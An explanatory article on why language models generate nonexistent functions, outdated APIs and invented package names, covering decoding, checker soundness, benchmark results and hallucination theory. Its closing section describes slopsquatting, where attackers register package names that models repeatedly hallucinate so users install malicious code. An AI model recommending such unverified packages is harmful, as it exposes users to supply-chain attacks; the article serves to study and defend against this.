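# Invented API calls and uncompilable code from language models, and what the proposed checks guarantee

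## How a language model writes code, and what makes code valid

Large language models are neural networks trained on huge collections of text, including source code, to predict how a text continues. Programmers use them to write, translate and repair software. Some ask for one function at a time, while others give the job to an agent, a model that can use tools such as a compiler or a package installer and act on the results. The resulting code may call a function that its library has never had, import a package that nobody has published, fail to compile, or compile but compute the wrong result. Engineers have tried many remedies, from feeding compiler messages back to the model to proving the finished program correct, and these differ in what they guarantee. Understanding why requires knowing how a model produces code and how many separate conditions a program must meet.

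### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A model reads and writes text in tokens, short pieces that are often parts of words. Its developers fix the vocabulary of tokens before training, usually by merging character sequences that often appear next to each other in a large sample of text. A compiler also splits code into tokens, but it follows the grammar of the programming language. It always splits `x+1` into a name, an operator and a number, with or without spaces around the `+`.

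In *TokDrift*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) studied what happens when a model's tokenizer and a programming language's grammar split code differently. In one of their examples, the tokenizer splits `.factorial` into `.factor` and `ial`, so the first token contains both the dot and part of the function's name. Adding a space after the dot makes no difference to a compiler, but it changed the model's translation of the program from wrong to right. The best of their nine models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, switched between a right and a wrong answer in about 6% of cases where a rewrite changed spacing or naming style without changing the meaning. Such mismatches are common. In *Are you going to finish that?* (2026), which covers six programming languages, punctuation fell inside a longer token at least half the time for every tokenizer except that of Gemma, Google's family of open models, where it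 did so 17% of the time.

To write the next token, the model takes in the request and all the code so far and computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function, which *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) describes as the last step of the computation, turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(t)=\frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\tau}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the score of token $t$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $\tau$ is the temperature. Raising the temperature spreads the probability more evenly across tokens, and lowering it toward zero concentrates the probability on the top token. Decoding is the procedure that turns these probabilities into text. The simplest method draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that marks the end.

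The probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, start from this product; with $x$ added for the user's request, it reads

$$P(w_1 \dots w_n \mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid x, w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-p sampling, one of the methods that *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) analyses, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p* and sets the probability of the rest to zero. After the words "My name", the older model GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so with *p* at 0.95 every other continuation is removed, including good ones such as "was". Because the cut depends only on probability,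 in code it can remove a real but rare function and keep a familiar-sounding invented one.

### The conditions a program must meet

Suppose a user wants Python code that downloads a JSON document (a common text format for structured data) from a web address. In the Requests library, `requests.get(url).json()` fetches the document and decodes it. Flask, a framework for writing web servers, has the similar-looking `request.get_json()`, which decodes data sent to the server. A model trained on many examples of both may write `requests.get_json(url)`. Requests has no such function, although the name is plausible.

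Whether a check rejects this line depends on which of five conditions it tests. Each condition assumes that the earlier ones hold. For each condition, the table gives a variant of the example that fails it.

| Condition | What checks it | When the fault appears in a statically typed language | When it appears in Python | Code that fails here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It parses | Parser | Before the program runs | Before the program runs | `requests.get(url.json()` |
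| Its names exist | Compiler's table of declared names, or a static analyser | Before the program runs | When the line runs | `requests.get_json(url)` |
| Its types agree | Type checker | Before the program runs | When the line runs | `requests.get(url)["title"]` |
| It builds and runs | Package installer, build tool, the run itself | During the build or the run | During installation or the run | `requests.get(url).json()["title"]`, if the document has no title |
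| It does what was asked | Tests, or a proof against a specification | Only if someone supplies them | Only if someone supplies them | The same line, if the user wanted the author |

The code in the first row is missing a bracket. In the third row, every function exists, but the code treats the response object returned by `requests.get` as a dictionary. The fourth row is sound Python, but it works only if the machine has the package, the server responds, and the response contains a title. The only fault in the last row is that the code solves a different problem from the one it was meant to solve, and both tests and proofs have limits in detecting that.

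The compiler of a statically typed language, such as TypeScript, Java or Rust, works out the type of each expression before the program runs. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a TypeScript example in which the next few characters can break any of the first three conditions. The program has stored a number as `num`, and the model has written as far as `parseInt(num`. If it adds a semicolon, the code no longer parses. If it adds `ber`, the name becomes `number`, which the program hasn't declared. If it adds `, 10)`, as CodeLlama 34B did, the code passes a number to a function that requires a string. Adding `.toString()` would be valid. The TypeScript compiler catches all three errors before the program runs.

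Python's interpreter checks only the grammar in advance. It looks up `get_json` only when it reaches the line, and then stops with an `AttributeError`. If the line is in a branch that handles a rare failure, the program can work for months before anyone finds the error. Static analysers, which examine a program for faults without running it, can do part of this check earlier. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) tests two of them, Mypy and Pyright, which need descriptions of each library's functions to check the calls.

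Researchers mostly measure the last condition, functional correctness, by running tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 short Python tasks for entry-level programmers, with three tests each. Pass@1 is the share of problems for which a model's single sampled program passes every test. Both sets are now too easy for the strongest models, which score 95% or more according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026). Researchers still use both sets for experiments on smaller open models, whose token probabilities they can inspect and change.

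### Why likely code need not be valid

During decoding, a language model ranks possible next tokens by likelihood, without checking them against a grammar, a table of declared names or a library. What it has learned of the programming language's rules only makes it tend to give rule-breaking tokens low scores. The exponential in the softmax formula is positive for every score, so under plain sampling every invalid program has some probability of being generated. Top-p sampling removes the least likely tokens, but an invalid token can remain if the model rates it likely enough.

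Even so, the tendency is strong. In 2021, Austin and colleagues pointed out that their models had learned Python's grammar from data, without anyone having to encode it. Even the smallest model, with 244 million parameters, wrote syntactically correct Python around 80% of the time. For the largest, with 137 billion, over 63% of failures were programs that ran but gave a wrong answer. Syntax errors are now rare in the output of code models, as *CodeTD* (2026) notes, and logical errors account for about 78% of incorrect programs.

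Language models produce valid output less often in unusual formats. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to write test scripts for the SQLite database, and only 2 of 500 samples fitted their grammar. The grammar required details such as a fixed timeout line, so the low rate reflects both a strict format and a weak model. It still shows how far the rate can fall when a format is rare in the model's training data.

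The probabilities only weakly indicate which programs are bad. Chen and colleagues drew 100 samples per HumanEval problem from a version of their model Codex and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token. This solved 44.5% of the problems, compared with 37.7% for a single sample and 77.5% when they used the tests to choose the sample. Choosing by total log-probability, which is equivalent to choosing by the product above, could do slightly worse than choosing at random. This is probably because each additional token multiplies the product by a factor below one, so the total favours short programs whether or not they are correct.

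More elaborate measures have not helped much. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) computed 17 uncertainty scores for programs from four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how well each score ranked failing programs above passing ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score for each combination of model and benchmark reached between 0.598 and 0.696. For one task, average confidence per token was similar for a correct program, which compared all pairs of elements in a list, and a faulty one, which compared only neighbours. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) reports 0.776 on somewhat larger models, but its combined score includes the result of running each program on tests that the model wrote, so part of the gain comes from executing the code rather than from the probabilities.

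### How small risks add up

Suppose that each token had a 0.1% chance of breaking the program, independently of the others. A function of 300 tokens would then have about a 74% chance ($0.999^{300}$) of not being broken, and a file of 3,000 tokens about a 5% chance. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces this style of argument to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who concluded in 2023 that models which write token by token are doomed on long outputs. The arithmetic is right, but the premise is wrong in two ways.

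The risk of error varies from token to token, since a model has almost no choice when it closes a bracket but many options when it picks a function. *EARL* (2025) measured the entropy of each token in generated code for hardware design. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many options. Over 80% of tokens had entropy below 0.15, and a small minority, mostly tokens that govern control or timing, exceeded 0.6. In *AdaDec* (2025), 87% of the points where generated code departed from the logic of a reference solution were at the start of a line.

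Unevenness by itself barely moves the 74%. Thirty tokens with a 1% risk each and 270 with none give $0.99^{30}$, which is again about 74%. What changes is the effect of length, because a longer program may add mostly safe tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues express this with two error rates:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key decisions with error rate $e_{\text{key}}$ and the rest have a much lower rate $e_{\text{non}}$. If $k$ grows slowly, so does the risk. They present the formula as a synthesis of other people's findings, and nobody has yet measured its quantities together on one benchmark. Their estimate that 5% to 10% of tokens are key comes from ordinary language, so it may not carry over to code.

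The errors also depend on one another. At 0.1% per token, a 300-token function contains 0.3 errors on average. If the errors are independent, about 26% of functions contain at least one and 74% contain none. If they always come in threes, only 10% of functions contain any. Some clustering is to be expected in code that uses libraries. Once a model has written `requests.get_json`, which does not exist, the call is in its context and the model may repeat it for the next download. The code that follows will also treat the result as a decoded document, as if the function existed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a general form of this effect, called self-conditioning, in which mistakes in a model's context make further mistakes more likely. According to the summary of that research in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect goes away when models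 reason at length before answering. The experiments used simple lookups and running sums, so it is still unclear how strong the effect is in code. The 74% figure illustrates how small risks multiply and is not an estimate for any real model.

### Hallucinations and ordinary errors

A missing bracket and a call to `requests.get_json` both break a program, but they are different kinds of fault. Miranda-Pena and colleagues reserve the word hallucination for code that is unfaithful to the facts of the world, meaning the libraries and interfaces that exist and the context that the user supplied. A syntax error, on their account, is more like a slip of grammar. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, offer a practical test: could a perfect debugger fix the code without changing what it is grounded in? For a wrong loop bound the answer is yes. For an import of `torchtext.secure_tokenizers`,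 a module that does not exist, it is no, because someone has to replace the import. The `get_json` line fails the same test. It is a hallucinated API call, a use of a function, class, method or parameter that does not exist in the library version in use. (An API is the set of functions, classes and parameters that a library or service offers to other programs.)

Miranda-Pena and colleagues count Python's attribute, import, module-not-found and type errors as signs of invented features. But a type error can also come from an ordinary mistake that involves no invented feature, such as adding a number to a string, so their counts probably include some of these mistakes.

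Other papers use the word "hallucination" much more broadly. Tian and colleagues, whose definition Miranda-Pena and colleagues discuss, treat code errors as one type of hallucination. *CodeTD* applies the term to any program that fails to solve its task. *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) reports a scheme that includes syntactic, runtime, functional and code-quality hallucinations, and finds no universally accepted taxonomy. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) starts with fabricated elements, which it distinguishes from generation errors, but its taxonomy also includes syntax mistakes. Hallucination rates from two papers may therefore measure different things. The narrow sense is more useful for choosing a remedy, because a grammar is enough to catch a missing bracket, while catching an invented function requires a record of what the library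 contains.

### Sound checkers, complete checkers and guarantees

A checker is anything that accepts or rejects programs. Let $L_T$ be the set of valid programs, meaning those that meet a given condition, and $L_C$ the set that the checker accepts. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) calls the checker sound if $L_C \subseteq L_T$, so that it accepts only valid programs, and complete if $L_T \subseteq L_C$, so that it accepts every valid program. Either property is trivial to get alone, because a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

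Soundness and completeness are relative to the condition being checked. Python's parser is sound and complete for checking whether a program parses. For checking whether all the program's names exist, it is complete but unsound, because it accepts `requests.get_json(url)` even though `requests` has no `get_json` function. A checker that allowed only `requests.get` and `requests.post` would be sound for the names in that library but incomplete, because it would reject `requests.put`, which also exists.

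Having both properties is especially hard when the checker has to judge unfinished programs, as it does in constrained decoding, where it rules out tokens that could not lead to a valid program. Until the rest of the program is written, a call to a function defined further down looks the same as a call to a function that does not exist. Biagiola and colleagues consider having both properties unrealistic in practice for constrained decoding, and would give up completeness first.

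A guarantee means that every program a procedure returns meets a stated condition. Soundness provides this guarantee, which even a 99.9% success rate does not. The guarantee holds only if the checker works from the same library version that the program will use, the checker is implemented correctly, and the model finishes generating the program. Mündler and colleagues, for example, guarantee well-typed code only upon termination, so their guarantee does not cover the fragment left when a model hits its token limit halfway through a function.

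## Calls to rarely seen APIs: why models invent function names

Requests, the library in the earlier example, is one of the most widely used in Python, so its real functions appear many times in a model's training data. Most functions of a large library appear in public code far less often. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for instance, offers thousands of operations through its Python library, some of which programmers hardly ever use. The rarer a function is in training data, the more likely a model is to get the call wrong, often by inventing a name.

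### Common and rare cloud calls

Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured this effect in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024), using a benchmark called CloudAPIBench. Each of its 622 Python tasks needs one particular call to AWS or to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The model receives the import lines, some variables and a comment describing what the next call should do, and must write that call. To estimate how often a model had seen each function, the researchers counted occurrences of its name in the relevant files of The Stack v2, a very large public collection of source code.

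A generated call was scored as valid if it had the right name and its arguments fitted a dummy function with the same required and optional arguments as the real one. Nothing ran in the cloud, so a valid call could still contain a wrong value. The table gives the percentage of valid calls for five of the twelve models.

| Model | Over 100 occurrences | 11 to 100 | 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 84 | 37 | 12 |
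| CodeGemma-7B | 88 | 53 | 12 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 89 | 57 | 25 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90 | 70 | 35 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 94 | 79 | 39 |

These models are old and their absolute scores are out of date, so the gap between the columns is more informative. GPT-4o solved 90% of HumanEval but failed on most of the rare calls. Rare functions might also be harder to call, so the researchers picked functions with a similar spread of required arguments in each class. The counts are only a proxy for what GPT-4o saw in training, because OpenAI has not published its training data.

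When GPT-4o failed on a rare function, it named a function that does not exist 53% of the time, misused the right function 34% of the time, and called a real but unsuitable function 13% of the time. Invented functions made up about a third of all its answers on tasks involving rare functions. The share of inventions is somewhat higher if it includes invented arguments, which are counted here as misuse.

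Models also invent endpoints, the addresses to which programs send requests for web services. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026), models without documentation invented 31% of endpoints on average, even excluding models that could not continue the code in valid syntax. Models did better on tasks from real projects, presumably because those use more common calls, though the experiment did not measure how common the calls were.

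### When documentation helps and when it hurts

Retrieval supplies a model with documentation, much as a programmer looks up an unfamiliar call. In Jain and colleagues' version, the model first writes a call without retrieved documentation. A search program uses that call to find documentation for functions with similar names and adds it to the prompt. The model then writes the call again.

How much documentation helps depends heavily on what it includes. For StarCoder2-3B with a search that always found the right function, adding only the function's name to the prompt raised the share of valid calls across all tasks from 42% to 53%. Adding the list of arguments as well raised it to 87%. The full documentation page raised it to 89% but used 13 times as many tokens as the name and arguments.

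Real searches sometimes return the wrong page. When the researchers set their search to include the right page only half the time, GPT-4o's valid calls to rare functions rose from 39% to 48%, but its valid calls to common functions fell from 94% to 55%. A model tends to follow the page in its prompt even when the page describes a different function. This does more harm on common functions because the model would usually have called them correctly without help, whereas it would usually have got rare ones wrong anyway. For StarCoder2-3B, documentation reduced valid calls to common functions unless the search was right more than 80% of the time.

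Jain and colleagues therefore retrieved documentation only when the first attempt looked doubtful. They applied two checks:

- Does the name appear in an index of all the AWS and Azure functions they had collected?
- Did the model give every token of the name a probability of at least 0.8?

If either answer was no, the system fetched documentation and the model tried again. With GPT-4o, it did so on 3% of common tasks and 51% of rare ones. Valid calls stayed at 94% for common functions and rose to 55% for rare ones, compared with 48% when always retrieving, probably because the system left correct first attempts alone. The index check was weaker by itself because it accepts real functions that do the wrong job and correct functions called with the wrong arguments.

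Across several models, a low probability for the least certain token in a function name was associated with invalid calls. Average confidence is a poor guide to whether a whole program works, since a program can fail for many reasons unrelated to uncertainty over a name. The procedure does not guarantee a valid call, because the system does not check the second attempt, and 45% of GPT-4o's calls to rare APIs were still invalid.

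### How a model arrives at a name that does not exist

Function names follow patterns. Many AWS function names consist of a verb, an underscore and an object, as in `get_item`, `delete_message` and `list_identity_pool_usage`. Suppose a service's names use 20 verbs and 50 objects, which allow 1,000 combinations. The service might define 60 of them, but the other 940 would follow the same pattern.

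Training raises the probability of the exact token sequence that spells a common function's name, but for a rare function, the probabilities at each step come mostly from similar names elsewhere. A model writing code to read a record from DynamoDB, an AWS database, may begin the function name with `fetch`, because other libraries use that verb for the same job. The real function is `get_item`, and no DynamoDB function starts with `fetch`, so no continuation gives a real name. Softmax still divides the whole probability among the available tokens, so the model continues with a likely one such as `_item`, and ordinary decoding never goes back to delete `fetch`.

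The cybersecurity researcher Joseph Spracklen, interviewed for the Communications of the ACM article *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, described models that "pin themselves in a corner" this way. He was talking about package names, but the same reasoning applies to functions, since the list of real names is finite in both cases.

The invented name then affects the code after it. Jain and colleagues cut 171 real programs just after the name of an AWS function and had three models continue them. When they replaced the real name with an invented one, such as `fetch_item` for `get_item`, the continuations resembled the original code less. The drop was small, 2 to 4 points on a 100-point similarity scale, but it occurred with all three models. This is some evidence that errors cluster in code that uses libraries.

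*Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues, 2026), a study of Android code, shows more directly how models recombine real pieces. It tested two open models on 51 snippets that used outdated Android functions. The prompt named the replacement for each function, so the models only had to write the code around it. Even so, 26 of Qwen2.5-32B's 51 results and 21 of Codestral-22B's contained invented names.

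The researchers divide these inventions into two classes. An atomic hallucination is a class, constant or static method (one called on a class rather than an object) that the library does not define. A scope-bound hallucination is a method called on an object that does not have it, whether the model made the method up or took it from another class. In one result, which contained both, the model wrote `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, a constant that does not exist, although `CONTENT_TYPE_MUSIC` does, and called `setStreamType`, a method of an older audio class, on an object of the new one. The two models produced 27 atomic and 53 scope-bound hallucinations in total.

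To detect such errors, Tileria and colleagues used the official specification to build a table of every public Android class, listing each class's constants and methods and what each method returns. Their tool then checks a chain of calls from left to right, without needing to compile or run the project. If the code creates an `AudioAttributes.Builder` and calls `setUsage`, the tool looks up that method and finds that it returns another `Builder`. If the next call is `setStreamType`, the tool looks under `Builder`, finds no such method and reports an error.

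Every hallucination the tool reported in this experiment was real, and it found 73% of the hallucinations in Qwen2.5's code and 90% of those in Codestral's. In the terms defined earlier, it was complete on this small sample, since it rejected no valid name, but it was not sound. It missed arguments of the wrong type, errors in callbacks (functions that the library calls later), and an invented method that had the same name as a real one but took different parameters. When GPT-5 mini judged the same code, only 67% of its reports were correct for Qwen2.5 and 50% for Codestral. A standard measure of similarity to the correct code did not help either, because a program can match the reference almost everywhere and still contain one invented constant.

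### Facts that training data show only once

One-way decoding explains why a model finishes a name it should not have started, but not why `fetch` had a high probability. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, leads to such errors even if the text contains none. They link generating an answer to the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid.

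Let $V$ be the set of valid answers and $E$ the set of plausible but wrong ones. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid answers drawn as in training, and half are wrong answers drawn evenly from $E$. The model's own probabilities can serve as a classifier for this test, which accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Write $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for the classifier's error rate (the letters stand for "Is-It-Valid") and $\text{err}$ for the probability that the model generates a wrong answer. Then

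$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted answers and the share of training answers that fall among them. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because if it were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would make the model fit its training data better.

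The inequality follows from the classifier's two kinds of mistake. If the classifier accepts a wrong answer, the model gives that answer a probability above $1/|E|$ and generates it that often. If the classifier rejects valid answers that occur in training, a calibrated model must place a matching amount of probability on rejected answers. Each rejected answer has probability at most $1/|E|$, so the valid ones hold at most $|V|/|E|$ in total, and the rest goes to wrong answers.

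Suppose a task has one right function name among 100 plausible ones, and the model has learned nothing about which is right. It gives each name a probability of 1%, just below the threshold of 1/99. The classifier therefore rejects every name and is wrong on half of the test, while $\delta$ is zero. The inequality then gives a minimum error rate of 98.99%, and the actual rate is 99%. For a function the model has learned well, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is close to zero and the inequality allows an error rate of zero.

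Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. For these, Kalai and colleagues prove a bound based on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question $c$. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. It uses Alan Turing's result that the share of items seen once in a sample estimates how likely the next item is to be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version, without questions or the option to decline, in *Calibrated Language Models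 Must Hallucinate* (2023). The bound is informative only for large training sets, because the term with $N$ is 0.90 for 10,000 examples and still 0.12 for a million.

API names fit this theory only in part. They follow conventions, so a model can guess some it has never seen, which should keep its error rate below the bound for patternless facts. The exact list of arguments may be closer to a patternless fact, such as a birthday. On CloudAPIBench, validity falls as functions become rarer, which is consistent with the theory. The benchmark does not test the singleton bound, because its lowest class combines functions that appear once with functions that appear ten times or never. The bound also assumes that the model has only its training data. Documentation in the prompt supplies the missing fact, which is why the right page could double StarCoder2-3B's share of valid calls.

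Spracklen's account is compatible with that of Kalai and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict because Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucinations come from badly chosen beginnings. A model that had learned DynamoDB's names perfectly would never begin with `fetch`. Incomplete knowledge leads the model to give `fetch` some probability, and one-way decoding prevents it from going back to change the word once it has been written.

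### Asking for something that does not exist

Models don't have to invent function names, because they can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid answer, and note that a program which answers from a fixed database and otherwise declines never hallucinates. They attribute the persistence of guessing to how developers test models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a refusal, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. They propose subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, so that guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds $t$. With $t$ at 0.9, a wrong answer would lose nine points. CloudAPIBench also discourages declining, since its instructions told chat models to write only the call.

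Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 requests that nobody can satisfy as stated, so the right response is usually to decline or point out the problem. Some ask for something mathematically impossible, and others name a function, header file or package that does not exist, such as a header called `rsa_fastfactor.h` in the encryption library OpenSSL. For comparison, they wrote 91 solvable tasks by making small changes to the impossible ones. They gave both sets to 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters.

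On the impossible requests, the models produced ungrounded answers 54% of the time and refused 31% of the time. In the remaining 15%, they gave sound answers without refusing, for instance by correcting a misspelled name. On the solvable tasks, they wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses. The models can evidently decline without becoming overcautious, but they often fail to do so when they should. In 19% of the hallucinations, the model warned that something in the request might not exist or that the task might be impossible, but wrote the code anyway.

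Hallucination rates on mathematical impossibilities fell from 84% for the smallest group of models to 32% for the largest. Rates for things that merely do not exist fell less, from 88% to 61%. A likely reason is that textbooks and forums discuss famous impossibility results at length, while hardly anyone writes that a particular function does not exist. Among the nonexistent things, models accepted invented Java APIs in 33% of cases (15% for the five largest models) and invented C headers in 76% (68% for the five largest). They did worst on some kinds of invented package.

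Models also hallucinated more often on requests framed as writing internal documentation (64%) than on those framed as coming from someone learning the language (43%). Each request had only one framing, so other differences between the requests may explain part of this gap.

MiniMax-M3, a 2026 reasoning model with 428 billion parameters, had the lowest overall rate, at 23%. On one solvable task it still invented two methods for Java's standard library, `CompletableFuture.delayedRun` and `BlockingQueue.shutdownNow`. It also reached its output limit without giving an answer on 28 of the 361 prompts, eight of them solvable.

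These rates measure how models respond when the user supplies the false name, not how often they invent names unprompted. Dasu and colleagues took one response per prompt and tested no closed models. A language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample.

### Libraries that change

A function can also exist in one version of a library but not in the one a program uses. Models learn from code written for many versions of a library, and libraries keep changing after training ends.

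*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) covers library changes that had probably already appeared in the models' training data. Each of its 328 Python problems names a library version and depends on a change that broke older code. One problem requires a violin plot in version 0.13.0 of the plotting library Seaborn. GPT-4o mini set the smoothing with the parameter `bw`, which that version had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. The best models of the time, including o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 48% to 51% of the problems. These scores are low partly because every problem involves a breaking change.

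Changes made after training are a harder case, since the model cannot have learned them. For *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 such changes from Python libraries and tested 11 older models, of which GPT-4o mini was the strongest. When the prompt only described the change, 75% of programs made some use of the new API, and 43% of those ran. Full documentation raised the figures to 93% and 66%, so roughly three in five programs both used the new API and ran. When the prompt also told the models to reason first and check their own code, about 74% of the programs that used the new API ran. The models had more trouble with modified functions than with new or replaced ones, possibly because the old way of calling them conflicts with the documentation.

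Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models in any of these experiments. Their new benchmark, *LibEvoBench*, covers 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, three widely used scientific libraries. In one task, the model receives real code with a call removed, along with a description of the missing function and the library's version number, and has to name the function. For functions that changed between versions, the table gives the percentage of answers that named a function found in no version of the library, then the percentage that named a real function other than the intended one.

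| Model | PyTorch: invented / real but wrong | NumPy: invented / real but wrong | SciPy: invented / real but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.7 / 5.1 | 1.2 / 13.0 | 0.5 / 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.1 / 8.7 | 4.8 / 12.7 | 0.5 / 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.8 / 7.9 | 5.1 / 13.1 | 5.0 / 8.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.3 / 10.6 | 6.0 / 11.6 | 1.6 / 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 18.3 / 17.4 | 9.3 / 20.2 | 8.4 / 15.7 |
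| GPT-4.1, for comparison | 15.6 / 20.1 | 6.2 / 15.8 | 7.3 / 10.2 |

The strongest models now invent function names much less often. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, invented a PyTorch name about a quarter as often as GPT-4.1. For NumPy and SciPy, every model in the table chose an existing function that was wrong more often than it invented one. Checking that a name exists cannot catch those errors. Some of these choices may be acceptable alternatives, though, because the scoring accepted only the function in the original code.

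Very few answers named a function from a different version. Cipollone and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that models distinguish between versions, because a model that fails tends to fall back on a common function that exists in most versions. Adding a description of the missing function to the prompt raised scores by 10 to 20 points, but also adding the version number didn't raise them further. The models evidently had not learned separate information about each version from their training data.

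Confusion between versions was more visible in parameters. When GPT-5.5 listed the parameters of changed PyTorch functions from memory, 6.3% of the parameters it gave belonged to another version and 6.5% had never appeared in any recorded version.

The main tests ran without tools or extended reasoning. In a smaller test on PyTorch, reasoning raised the scores of three models, but they still did worse on functions that had changed, especially in recent versions. An agent could look up the documentation. Cipollone and colleagues argue that it will do so only if something suggests its knowledge is out of date, but outdated code that still runs gives no such sign.

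### Libraries that no model has seen

Companies also write libraries for their own use, and these are usually absent from public training data. Michael Pradel, a software engineering researcher at the University of Stuttgart, told Communications of the ACM that the risk of hallucination is much greater with such libraries because models have not been trained on the code. *Learning from Execution* (2026) reports that training a model on such a library is often impractical because examples are few and the library keeps changing. Most methods therefore retrieve documentation instead.

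One of them, De-Hallucinator, by Pradel and Aryaz Eghbali, searches the project for functions with names similar to the invented one, because an invented name often resembles the real one. It then adds these functions to the prompt and has the model try again.

Extra context can help models avoid inventing libraries while they still invent functions in real ones. *XREPOTEST* (2026) is a benchmark in which models write tests for whole software projects in several languages. When models writing Go tests were given project context, invented libraries fell from 23% to 4% of API hallucinations, while invented functions in real libraries rose from 71% to 86%. These are shares of all API hallucinations, so the number of invented functions did not necessarily grow.

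*To See is Not to Master* (2026) found that models often called private functions wrongly even when the prompt contained the exact specifications they needed, as it would with perfect retrieval. On CloudAPIBench, by contrast, the right specification brought a small model to 87%. The tasks probably explain much of the difference, since CloudAPIBench asks for a single call, while work with a private library may require several interdependent calls. *To See is Not to Master* proposes PriCoder, which generates practice problems from the library and trains the model on them. This training substantially improved the results.

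## Invented package names and the attacks they allow

A call to a function that does not exist fails when the program reaches it. An invented package name can do more harm, because anyone can create a package with that name. Programmers install most Python packages from PyPI and most JavaScript packages from npm, which are public registries where installers look up code by name. Both accept uploads from anyone. If models keep recommending an unregistered name, an attacker can register it and upload malicious code for users to install. A package can run code during installation, so the attack may succeed before the user's own program starts.

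The attack is called slopsquatting. The word combines "slop", slang for careless AI output, with typosquatting, the older practice of registering misspellings of popular package names. Seth Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, coined the term, and the security company Socket helped popularize it in an April 2025 blog post.

### How often models invented packages in 2024

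Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of package hallucination, in which generated code refers to packages that do not exist, in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024, presented at USENIX Security 2025). They collected 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 models. Half of the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages.

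A program's import statements don't reliably show which packages it needs, because a module's name can differ from that of the package that contains it. For example, a program imports `cv2` to use the image-processing package `opencv-python`. The researchers therefore collected names from install commands and also asked each model which packages its code and the original task required. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from their January 2024 lists of all PyPI and npm packages.

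On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, did not exist, compared with 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. Together, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

An invented name is more useful to an attacker if the model produces it repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. Only one of the 16 models produced any given name in 81% of cases.

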